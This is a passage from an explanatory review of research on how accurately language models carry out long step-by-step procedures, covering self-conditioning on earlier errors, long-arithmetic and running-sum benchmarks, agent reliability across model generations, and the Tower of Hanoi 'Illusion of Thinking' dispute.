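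They suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in the prompt, including patterns of mistakes. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) found a related effect in 22 models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, all with thinking off. Armstrong inserted "yes" or "no" as the model's answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a different question about chess. Changing the inserted word shifted the next answer. Removing a single pattern from the model's internal activity eliminated at least 83% of the shift in every model. Many of the questions were matters of opinion, so the experiment shows how a model's own answers influence later ones, but not that they cause arithmetic mistakes.

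A hundred turns is also a fairly short run. Some models that handled 100 turns without trouble became steadily less accurate when Sinha and colleagues extended the task. Near-perfect accuracy at turn 100 therefore doesn't mean that a large model will stay accurate on longer runs.

To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimated the share of failures that resembled self-conditioning at about 20% on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (shopping tasks) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They caution that judging whether a step was correct is subjective on such tasks. An agent may also repeat a failed search because it lacks a better plan, which would not be an execution error.

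Agents can also leave mistakes outside their context. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that researchers had established self-conditioning using invented histories that were not connected to a real environment. If an agent has saved a wrong figure in a file, deleting the record of that action from its history leaves the figure in place and removes a clue that it is there.

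### Thinking before each answer

Asking an ordinary model to write a chain of thought did not remove self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues generated histories for Gemma 3 that included written working, and accuracy still fell as the share of errors in those histories rose. They consider this test less reliable than the others because the artificial working might differ from what the model would have written, and because models stopped reasoning altogether if the history contained no working.

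By contrast, Qwen3 models with thinking enabled had about the same accuracy at turn 100 no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the right result, which may weaken its tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. The software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model may work out each turn more independently. They found no references to earlier answers in the models' thinking. The context still contains the dictionary and every word the user has supplied, so in principle a model can rebuild the total without using its own earlier answers.

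Deleting old turns helped models that do not think. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns, and it stayed accurate for longer when they kept fewer of them. This works in the running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but it would not work if a later step depended on a deleted detail. Deleting turns also shortens the context, so this experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from removing mistakes.

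A summary can keep the information a model needs and drop the rest. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models had to track a changing state over 100 turns. Their accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns when they received the full history, but a verified summary of the state preserved it. The paper does not show whether models could maintain and verify such a summary themselves.

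Thinking offers less protection when the mistake is a wrong solution to the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each one before writing their own. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A single wrong solution cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 78% to 43%, and Qwen3-8B's from 76% to 33%. After seeing a wrong solution, the models also wrote solutions that were closer to it in structure than the ones they wrote from scratch. Across several tasks, accuracy usually stayed well below normal even when the models were told that the supplied solution was wrong.

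The strongest models were much less affected. On hard problems from four mathematics competitions, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro about 4, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each lost up to 35. Quadrupling the number of parameters within the Qwen3 family did little to help. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro differ from the Qwen3 models in both size and training, so the comparison doesn't show why they lost less.

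These results limit what the running-sum task can show about thinking. In that task, a model can recalculate the total and disregard its earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues required their models to examine the wrong solution. Their tasks also involve planning, because the models must find a solution as well as execute it.

Length can still affect thinking models. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that extra context made two such models reason more briefly and check their work less often. Inserting an instruction to recheck everything narrowed the accuracy gap, but the instruction worked better without the extra context.

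### Which part of a step goes wrong

When a running total is wrong, we can't tell from the total alone whether the model looked up the wrong number, added incorrectly or lost the previous total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored the parts of each step separately in a 400-step record-keeping task. Each message contains a short code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model has to reply with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code has appeared before, it has to report a duplicate instead. The model's earlier answers, including any mistakes, stay in the context.

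Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines, using Qwen3-8B with thinking off. The parts behaved very differently:

- **Recognising duplicates:** On one machine, the hazard rate, here the chance of a first error of this kind at a given step, rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. The other machine gave almost the same result.
- **Counting records:** The model made no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine.
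- **Copying the code and adding:** The error rate after step 200 was 1.3 times the earlier rate on one machine and 1.5 times on the other. Both estimates are too uncertain to distinguish a stable rate from one that doubled.

Recognising duplicates gets harder during the run, which explains at least some of the increase. Codes can return after gaps of 150 or 300 steps only late in the task. When codes returned after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards, so it did not get worse at recognising duplicates over these shorter gaps. But the number of new codes it wrongly reported as duplicates rose from 1 in 3,860 to 39 in 3,740, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse them with.

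Self-conditioning cannot explain all of the increase. In an exploratory check, Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, so the model had no mistakes to condition on. The rate of duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one machine, with a similar change on the other. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate.

Larger models did much better on this part of the task. After step 173, the hazard rate for duplicates was 1.3% at 8 billion parameters, 0.16% at 14 billion and about 0.05% at 32 billion, although the last figure rests on only two errors. Counting followed a less regular pattern, failing in 14 of 20 runs at 4 billion parameters, in none at 8 or 14 billion, and in 2 at 32 billion.

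When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record, Qwen3-8B lost count in all 20 runs on both machines, but its copying and addition errors did not measurably increase. Information that helps with one part of a procedure can also disrupt another. A list of the codes already seen reduced duplicate errors to about a quarter of their usual rate on one machine, but it had the same effect on the count as the irrelevant text.

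Serval then added 10 to a single count in the history. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high about 20 steps later. The model had kept adding one correctly, so the mistake persisted without causing new errors. When each later message included the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

A single reminder was less effective in a related test with irrelevant text before every record. Of the 15 runs in which the count went wrong, 8 recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of those later failed again. Repeating the reminder at every step prevented counting errors in all 20 runs, but a program had to supply the correct count.

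Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a task that required it to carry more information between steps. The model had to calculate an MD5 hash, a fixed-length code that a standard algorithm derives from a piece of text, which took 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic exactly, but the model had to call them in the right order and pass along four large numbers. On one provider's service, 34 runs produced a hash, and 21 of those hashes were correct.

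Under the constant-accuracy formula, that success rate corresponds to about one error in 400 calls. Another 71 runs on the same service produced no hash, though Pai and Xian had abandoned some of these during development. Counting all 71 as failures would raise the error rate to about one in 120 calls. The most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round. Pai and Xian also found skipped and repeated calls.

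Runs succeeded far less often when the software did not return the model's earlier reasoning to it at each turn. Putting exactly the same text in the model's visible replies did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls.

On the running sum, by contrast, Qwen3 did well even though the software deleted its earlier thinking. The Qwen3 models could recompute the total from the user's words, while gpt-oss-120b had to keep track of its position in a longer procedure. Its failure with the relocated text suggests that it also relied on having its reasoning in the usual format. Deleting old reasoning is therefore not a safe general remedy for self-conditioning.

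*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) suggests that fresh reasoning can help more than an accurate record of the current state. In its state-tracking task, Qwen3-8B violated the rules in 49% of attempts without reasoning. Giving the model an accurate table of the state reduced this to 32%, while letting it reason about the state reduced it to 6%. Filler text of the same length did not have this effect. A reminder was enough for Serval's count, where the model only had to add one, but when the state is more complicated, a model may need to work out which moves it allows.

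### When the model follows its own mistake

Written reasoning makes long procedures possible, but it also gives the model a record that may be wrong. Xin (2026) measured both effects in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, using a puzzle in which four letters start in four boxes and the prompt lists up to 24 swaps. The model either writes the position of every letter after each swap or gives only the final arrangement.

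With written steps, Qwen3-14B was almost perfect at every length, solving 99.7% of problems with 24 swaps. Without them, it solved 58% of problems with two swaps but did no better than chance on problems with four or more. The other capable models also fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among the 24 possible arrangements. Larger models in this range could do slightly more without written steps, but none could reliably carry out four swaps. Xin turned off Qwen3's thinking mode throughout.

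Xin then replaced one of the model's written arrangements with a different one and let the model continue. If a model relies on what it has written, it should apply the remaining swaps to the altered arrangement and reach the corresponding wrong answer. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did this in 18% of cases, compared with 99.6% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Part of the gap is due to other mistakes, which small models often make. Among problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the change, the rates were 44% and 99.6%.

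No model returned to the correct sequence in more than 6% of cases, and Qwen3-14B almost never did. A larger model was therefore better at carrying out the procedure but no better at detecting that its written state was wrong. It could have done so only by repeating every earlier swap, because the altered arrangement looked as plausible as the correct one.

This result also helps define the limits of self-conditioning. To reach the answer expected from the altered arrangement, Qwen3-14B had to carry out all the remaining swaps correctly. The one inserted mistake therefore spoiled the result without making later swaps noticeably less accurate. Sinha and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they put many mistakes in a long history and required immediate answers. Neither experiment shows how many mistakes it takes before a model that writes out its steps begins to make more.

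Models correct inserted errors more often on some other tasks. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), they corrected them in 27% of continuations. Xin also cites Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, who found that larger models lost less accuracy when errors were inserted into mathematical working. Xin's explanation is that the original question often contains enough information to recalculate a wrong number, whereas a model in the box puzzle has to start again. Larger models may therefore recover better when checking is easy, even if they don't when checking means redoing the whole procedure.

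### Do mistakes multiply faster in larger models?

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that error rates rise proportionally more during a run in larger models. Chakrabarti had models write long factual answers, then used Claude with web search to check individual claims. Larger models made fewer unsupported claims at the start of an answer, but their rate of unsupported claims rose by a larger percentage by the end.

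The table shows Qwen3's results on one set of questions. Multiplying the starting rate by the reported relative increase gives the approximate rate at the end.

| Parameters | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative increase | Implied rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% |
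| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% |

The largest model's error rate rises by far the most in relative terms, but it still ends lower than any other model's. It rises by about 17 percentage points, compared with 23 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The same rise is larger in relative terms when the starting rate is lower. These figures support the claim that accuracy declines during an answer, but not the broader claim that larger models are less reliable.

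Chakrabarti also measured how often one unsupported claim followed another. To reduce the influence of unfamiliar topics, the study compared answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. At 0.6 billion parameters, 74% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with 80% of those that followed an unsupported one. At 8 billion, the rates were 29% and 50%. The larger model made fewer errors in both cases, but the ratio between the two rates rose from 1.08 to 1.71. The gap was about 20 percentage points at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the influence of an earlier error persisted but did not clearly grow over that range.

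Another experiment gives stronger evidence that token selection contributes to these errors. Chakrabarti used a larger model to identify risky points in a smaller model's answer and adjusted the smaller model's token selection there. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. The method needs the larger model throughout, so it is mainly a test of the explanation.

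These findings have limited relevance to algorithms. A model writing a biography may state well-known facts first and leave obscure ones, such as the date of a minor award, for later. Errors would then increase even if earlier mistakes had no influence. In a controlled execution task, the model has all the necessary facts. Chakrabarti also kept thinking turned off and excluded reasoning chains and code from the study's scope. The running-sum experiment is more relevant to algorithms because it held the length and the facts constant and changed only the share of mistakes in the history.

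## How many more steps can each new generation of models carry out?

In October 2026, the three strongest commercial models in one test added pairs of 100-digit numbers without a mistake. In a test of 2025 models, every model working without code made a significant number of mistakes as the numbers approached 100 digits. The newer models do better, but the two tests allowed different amounts of reasoning, so the results don't show how many more steps each new generation can carry out.

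### How long a sum fits in one reply

The running-sum experiments described so far mostly supplied the words over many turns. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave the model the whole list of words at once and asked for the total in a single reply. They used a binary search to find the longest list that the model summed correctly at least 80% of the time, trying a longer list after each pass and a shorter one after each failure.

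| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | one in 9,750 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | one in 1,940 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | one in 1,720 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | one in 540 steps |

The per-step error rates in the last column are calculated from the length shown, assuming a constant rate and 80% accuracy. Only the total had to be right, so a thinking model could make a mistake and correct it before answering. The rates therefore reflect only uncorrected errors, and the model may have made more.

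All four models date from the spring and summer of 2025, so these results do not show a trend over time. The eighteenfold gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lies within one generation, and a later Gemini model could improve that much on this test without surpassing GPT-5.

Models completed very few steps when they had to answer without writing out their working. Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 all failed on lists of more than six words. Kimi K2 failed despite having about a trillion parameters, some thirty times as many as the two smallest models. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps, whereas DeepSeek-R1, its thinking version, completed more than 100.

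Sinha and colleagues warn that the single-reply test may not stay useful. The order of the words doesn't affect their sum, so a network could in theory look up all the numbers at once and add them within a fixed number of layers. A future model that learned to do this would get a high score without carrying out a long sequence of steps. The turn-by-turn version doesn't have this weakness, because the model receives each new word only after it has answered the previous turn.

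They therefore built a harder version in which each word stands for a two-by-two matrix, a table of four numbers, and the model has to multiply the matrices in order. Researchers generally believe that no network with a fixed number of layers can do this for chains of every length. Without written working, none of the models could multiply even two matrices. As before, letting the models think substantially raised the number of steps they could carry out. But multiplying two of these matrices takes eight ordinary multiplications and four additions, so a step in this version is much larger than a step in the running sum.

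### Long arithmetic on the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published results from either version for GPT-5.5, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3 or Gemini 4. The closest substitute is a test of long arithmetic in *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026). It consists of 100 sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and 120 products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. There are 20 problems at each length, and only an exactly correct answer counts. Mohsenvand ran the commercial models on 31 October 2026 at high reasoning effort, with at most 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer together.

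The table shows six of the ten language models tested. The first four columns of results are out of 20.

| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products | All 220 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
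| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 156 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 149 |

The three commercial models got every product right. Working out the 120 products by the method taught in school takes about 15,600 single-digit multiplications, as well as many additions. The models' only errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

The sums contain 28,800 columns of digits in total. If each of GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers began with a single slip, its error rate was about one in 9,600 columns. Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be from one in 3,300 to one in 46,000. The estimate is close to the rate implied for GPT-5 on the running sum, but adding two digits and a carry is a different operation from looking up a word and adding its value to a total, so the similar rates don't show that progress has stalled.

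GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave seven wrong answers between them. All seven were finished, well within the token limit, and had the same form as correct answers. Some had a single wrong digit and others had hundreds, up to 637.

Many of the other failures came from running out of tokens rather than from execution errors in this sense. A thousand-digit sum leaves only about 33 tokens per column, and a reply that hit the limit counted as wrong. This caused 9 of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 failures and 68 of the 71 failures by gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The 68-problem gap between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-6.1 Sol therefore shows mainly that the newer model can finish long calculations within the limit, and is much weaker evidence of how often each model gets a column wrong. By contrast, 46 of Gemma 4 31B's 64 failures were wrong answers in completed replies.

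In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier generation of models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sums of 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length. Most models were already making errors at 20 digits. The mistakes were mostly of two kinds. In some, the model shifted one number a few places relative to the other. In others, it carried a one when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when a column added up to 10. These two kinds account for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's.

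Bie and colleagues concluded that scaling alone was unlikely to solve the problem. Nine months later, leading models allowed to reason at length had largely solved it at 100 digits, although 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. It is unclear whether scaling was responsible, because the earlier prompt asked the model to "write just the answer", while the later test only specified where to put the final answer and ran with reasoning set high. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts and found none that did significantly better, so the wording may matter less than the reasoning setting.

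The evidence on other procedures comes from older models. In program tracing, a model predicts the lines that a program prints as it runs. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, reproduced only 5.6% of the traces exactly. The test kept only the 75 hardest traces in each of 14 programming languages, judged by the scores of three other models, so this is not a typical success rate. The best-known results on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle also come from 2025 models. Panda and colleagues' tests of supplied arithmetic procedures don't provide newer evidence, because they included no commercial frontier models.

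### Gains inside the network and gains from longer reasoning

A newer model may carry out more steps because its network does more work in a forward pass, which is one run through all the layers to produce one token. It may instead write down more intermediate results and so spread the procedure over many forward passes.

The running-sum results strongly suggest that the 2025 models can carry out more steps because of written reasoning. Without written working, models with about 30 billion to a trillion parameters all managed six steps or fewer. DeepSeek's model managed fewer than four steps this way, while its thinking version managed more than 100. Xin also found that models relied on written steps in the box puzzle.

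The limit on unwritten steps may partly reflect how developers train models. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested whether models could discover and carry out several planning steps within a single forward pass. Each model was trained on problems of only one depth and received credit only if it got every hidden step right. Models of all sizes, from small ones trained from scratch to pretrained language models, discovered only fairly short strategies. But the paper cites earlier work in which even small models performed at least 15 such steps almost perfectly after training that began with easy problems and moved on to harder ones. A network may therefore be able to carry out more internal steps than it learns to use in ordinary training.

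That test requires a model to find the steps as well as execute them, so the depths it measures don't apply directly to procedures the model is given. Abilities that run inside the network may also improve at different rates. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that the limit on counting has barely changed from one generation to the next.

Longer written reasoning helps only if the model can organise it and stop. The smallest model in Mohsenvand's test, Qwen3.5-0.8B, solved 23 of the 220 problems without a chain of thought and only 3 with one. All 217 failures with a chain of thought came from running out of tokens, even though the token limit was eight times higher than without one. On products of two-digit numbers, the model's score fell from 15 out of 20 to 3.

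### Fewer steps and more reliable steps

A newer model may also finish a job in fewer steps. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long tasks that they carry out by typing commands into a computer. On its reconstruction tasks, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 37 steps and 26 minutes to reach a solution, compared with 67 steps and 36 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two models also used their steps differently. In the first 40 steps of runs that lasted at least that long, 28% of GPT-6 Astra's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About a third of GPT-6 Astra's commands wrote or edited files, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

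An agent that takes fewer steps can succeed more often even if each step is no more reliable. If two agents each have a 1% chance of a fatal error at every step, one that needs 67 steps would succeed 51% of the time, and one that needs 37 would succeed 69% of the time. A higher pass rate on a real task therefore doesn't show that the newer model makes fewer execution errors. Choosing a shorter route is better planning, although a model that repeats a command may also have lost track of earlier results.

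Modest differences in reliability still matter over a long task. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divided terminal tasks into segments and measured how often models passed the segments they reached. The rate was 88% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 74% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Multiplying these rates over six segments gives predicted success rates of 46% and 16%, close to the observed 47% and 16%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed about half as often per segment and completed all six about three times as often. Each segment contains many actions and some planning, so these are not per-step error rates.

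Such comparisons are harder to interpret when models can correct their mistakes. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) tested ten models on extending and reorganising a growing Python program. After a failed test, the model got one chance to correct its code. GPT-5 completed the longest chains of steps and recovered most often, but some smaller models also recovered well without completing especially long chains. Two models with chains of the same length may therefore differ in how many mistakes they make and how many they repair.

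### Exceptions to steady progress

General ability doesn't guarantee a low error rate on every simple operation. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) had six models play a guessing game, with the same model acting as both questioner and answerer. The questioner sees between 4 and 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and has to identify the target paragraph. The answerer sees only the target and replies "Yes" or "No" to each question. The questioner gets just enough questions to find the target if each answer rules out half of the remaining paragraphs, so it gets ten questions for 1,024 paragraphs.

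A single wrong reply usually loses the game because it rules out the target. The questioner never sees the target, so it can't detect the mistake. Potash used three models as judges to check the replies against the paragraphs.

Five of the models gave wrong replies in 0 to 3.5% of judged rounds, depending on the number of paragraphs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 3.3 to 20.8%. Claude Opus 5 won 28 of its 68 games, while the other five won between 45 and 56 each. Averaged over all games, Potash's estimates imply an error rate of about 10% per round for Claude Opus 5 and 0.6% for Grok 4.6, the most reliable at answering. The constant-accuracy formula converts these rates to 50% horizons of about 7 and 115 rounds.

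Of the 34 Claude Opus 5 replies that all three judges considered wrong, 32 were "No", although the instructions explicitly warned against falling back on that answer. In one case, the model denied that the subject was a musician or singer, even though the paragraph began by describing him as a Chinese singer. Potash does not explain the bias toward "No".

The answerer's job is close to execution, because the model is usually given the relevant facts and only has to apply the question to them. The questioner's job also involves planning. In 62% of the five leading models' losses, every answer was correct but the questions failed to separate the target from another paragraph. For Claude Opus 5, 80% of losses came from wrong answers. The overall win rate does not show this difference.

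The result is striking, but each model played only eight games for most sizes and four for the smallest. The judges disagreed with one another on about 2% of judgements, so the test can't reliably rank models whose error rates are that low. Most questioners ran at high reasoning effort, but Gemini 3.8 Flash ran at medium because it used up its token limit at the higher setting. More reasoning did not reliably bring more wins. With 1,024 paragraphs, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 30,000 tokens per game and Grok 4.6 about 134,000, and each won five of eight games.

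Potash's game shows that a recent, highly ranked model can have a large error rate on a simple operation when its contemporaries do not. It doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 was worse than its predecessor, because Potash tested no earlier Claude model. Claude Opus 5.5, the later model in Mohsenvand's test, was within one problem of the best commercial model on long arithmetic, but that result doesn't show whether it still had the bias towards "No".

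*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar et al., 2026) tested five models on three kinds of sequential task. On two of them, the strongest models kept more than 92% of their accuracy from each step to the next and still solved a meaningful share of 50-step problems. On the third, every model's accuracy collapsed by about five steps, whatever its general ability. The best model had a 50% horizon of 4.7 steps. A new generation could therefore make large gains on one procedure and almost none on another.

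Chapra and colleagues also found that 14.5% of correct answers across the benchmark followed incorrect intermediate reasoning. Tests that check only the final answer, including the single-reply running sum and the long-arithmetic problems, can miss these errors.

### Why comparing generations cannot isolate size

Each new generation usually differs from the last in training methods, data and amount of reasoning as well as size, and developers of commercial models often don't disclose the size. Even small design choices can affect execution. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and Bie and colleagues found that it was significantly more accurate at adding numbers whose length was a multiple of three. Splitting up digits differently could change its score on long sums without making the network larger.

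The mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text may also matter. In the single-reply running sum, Qwen3-Next did better than some larger models that use only standard attention, in which the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Qwen3-Next combines standard attention with a mechanism that needs less compute and keeps a compressed summary of the text. Sinha and colleagues take its result as a hint that architecture affects how many steps a model can execute, though Qwen3-Next also differs from those models in training.

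Mohsenvand's main experiment shows that a model's performance can change a lot while its size stays almost constant. Mohsenvand took Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that had solved at most 23 of the 220 problems, added about 1.2% more parameters, and trained them on the individual steps of pencil-and-paper arithmetic. An ordinary program lays out each problem on a grid and shows the model three cells at a time. The model supplies the digits of the result, and the program writes them down and moves to the next cells.

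Only 2,446 different views can occur in these procedures. The original model handled 12 of them correctly, and the trained model handled all of them. Mohsenvand proved that a model correct on every view will be correct on problems of any length, provided the program around it also works correctly. The trained model solved all 220 problems, three more than GPT-6.1 Sol.

This result doesn't mean that a small model can match GPT-6.1 Sol when the small model has to write out its own working, because here the program keeps track of the position in the calculation and removes everything else from the model's view. The model never has to find the right digits in a long context. A version also trained to hold conversations and to use the grid when it needed exact arithmetic scored 5.8 percentage points below the original model on school word problems that Mohsenvand had not used during development.

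## Are failures on long procedures random slips or a fixed limit?

On many long procedures, a model's accuracy stays close to 100% up to a certain length and then falls quickly. Either a fixed limit or a build-up of small errors can produce this curve. Accumulated error describes the results well for most of the repetitive procedures tested. Counting identical symbols is an exception, because models seem to use up a limited internal resource. Neither problem appears to be inherent in the design of language models, since a small network trained for the purpose has run programs for thousands of steps without a mistake.

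### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication and dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller versions of it. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026), Raju and Netrapalli describe the earlier paper as concluding that the networks lack the expressive power to compute functions made by chaining simpler functions together.

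*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) made a related claim that drew much wider attention in June 2025. It tested thinking models on four puzzles whose size can be varied. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

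Researchers at Apple sampled 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size from models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to nearly zero. Thinking models solved larger puzzles than their non-thinking counterparts before their accuracy also collapsed. Near that point, they began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their token limit.

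Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping (in which red and blue checkers swap sides along a line by sliding and jumping). Performance did not improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size. Carrying out an algorithm should take less work than inventing one, so they concluded that the models had a limited ability to follow logical steps.

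Execution errors would give the same result, because supplying an algorithm doesn't help a model that already knows it. Measuring size in disks also makes the drop look sharper, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model with a constant error rate per move that solves 7 disks 80% of the time would solve 8 disks about 64% of the time, 9 disks 41%, 10 disks 17% and 11 disks 3%.

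Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen could afford only a few trials.

Lawsen also found a clear mistake in the original experiment. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues counted those cases as failures.

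Another objection, that models ran out of room to write the moves, was weaker. In a revised version, Lawsen calculated that 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, but most models collapsed before 9. Lawsen then suggested that models chose to cut their answers short, and quoted one that said it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that Lawsen had meant the paper as a joke and that it was full of errors.

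In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs and pointed out that most models already failed at three, which takes 11 moves. They also showed that errors came early in Tower of Hanoi, with the first wrong move typically at around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with 10 disks. Setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero did not prevent the collapse. It then failed at 8 disks, whereas with normal sampling it solved 18% of those puzzles.

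The early errors are good evidence that token limits were not the main cause, but they don't show that the models failed to understand the puzzle. Lawsen's program test suggests that the models knew the algorithm, although the program is a textbook example they had probably seen in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, so the errors don't point to a maximum number of moves either.

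### What later tests of the puzzles found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about 8 disks or more. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves.

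That large puzzle can be solved by repeating an easy pattern, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is across. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, a much shorter puzzle with very few valid solutions. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty when the puzzles differ.

In another test, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a software tool that showed the new position after each move. The models no longer had to keep track of the disks, yet they collapsed at smaller sizes than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often looped, repeating earlier sequences of moves when they returned to a position. The full list of past moves stayed in the context, so the models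 may have been continuing their own pattern, but the experiment did not test this. Su and colleagues ran each setting only once.

In both studies the model had to find its own way to the goal, so it could fail at planning by making legal moves that led nowhere. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested execution more directly by supplying the strategy to newer models, including GPT-5.2. Requesting each move separately, with only the current position in the prompt, generally worked better than asking for the whole solution in one reply.

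On Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate in these separate requests was at most 8% at any move, so no particular move stopped it. On Checkers Jumping, by contrast, most failures came from a few positions that a given model consistently got wrong. Nobody appears to have published results on these puzzles for the leading models of late 2026.

### How small errors can produce a sudden drop

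Raju and Netrapalli propose an explanation for errors on long procedures that doesn't involve a failure of reasoning. It applies to transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, when they do repetitive tasks on a small set of symbols, such as digits.

For each new token, a transformer's attention mechanism gives every earlier token a weight. To add two long numbers, a model needs only one digit from each number and a carry at every column. Nearly all the weight should go to those tokens, but a little may go to irrelevant ones. The argument has five steps:

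1. Imagine an ideal network that always gets the task right, and a second network with slightly different settings that reproduces the real model's answers. At each token, the difference between their outputs is the error.
2. A network's last stage picks the token closest to its output. A small error therefore has no effect, but an error larger than some threshold τ produces a wrong token.
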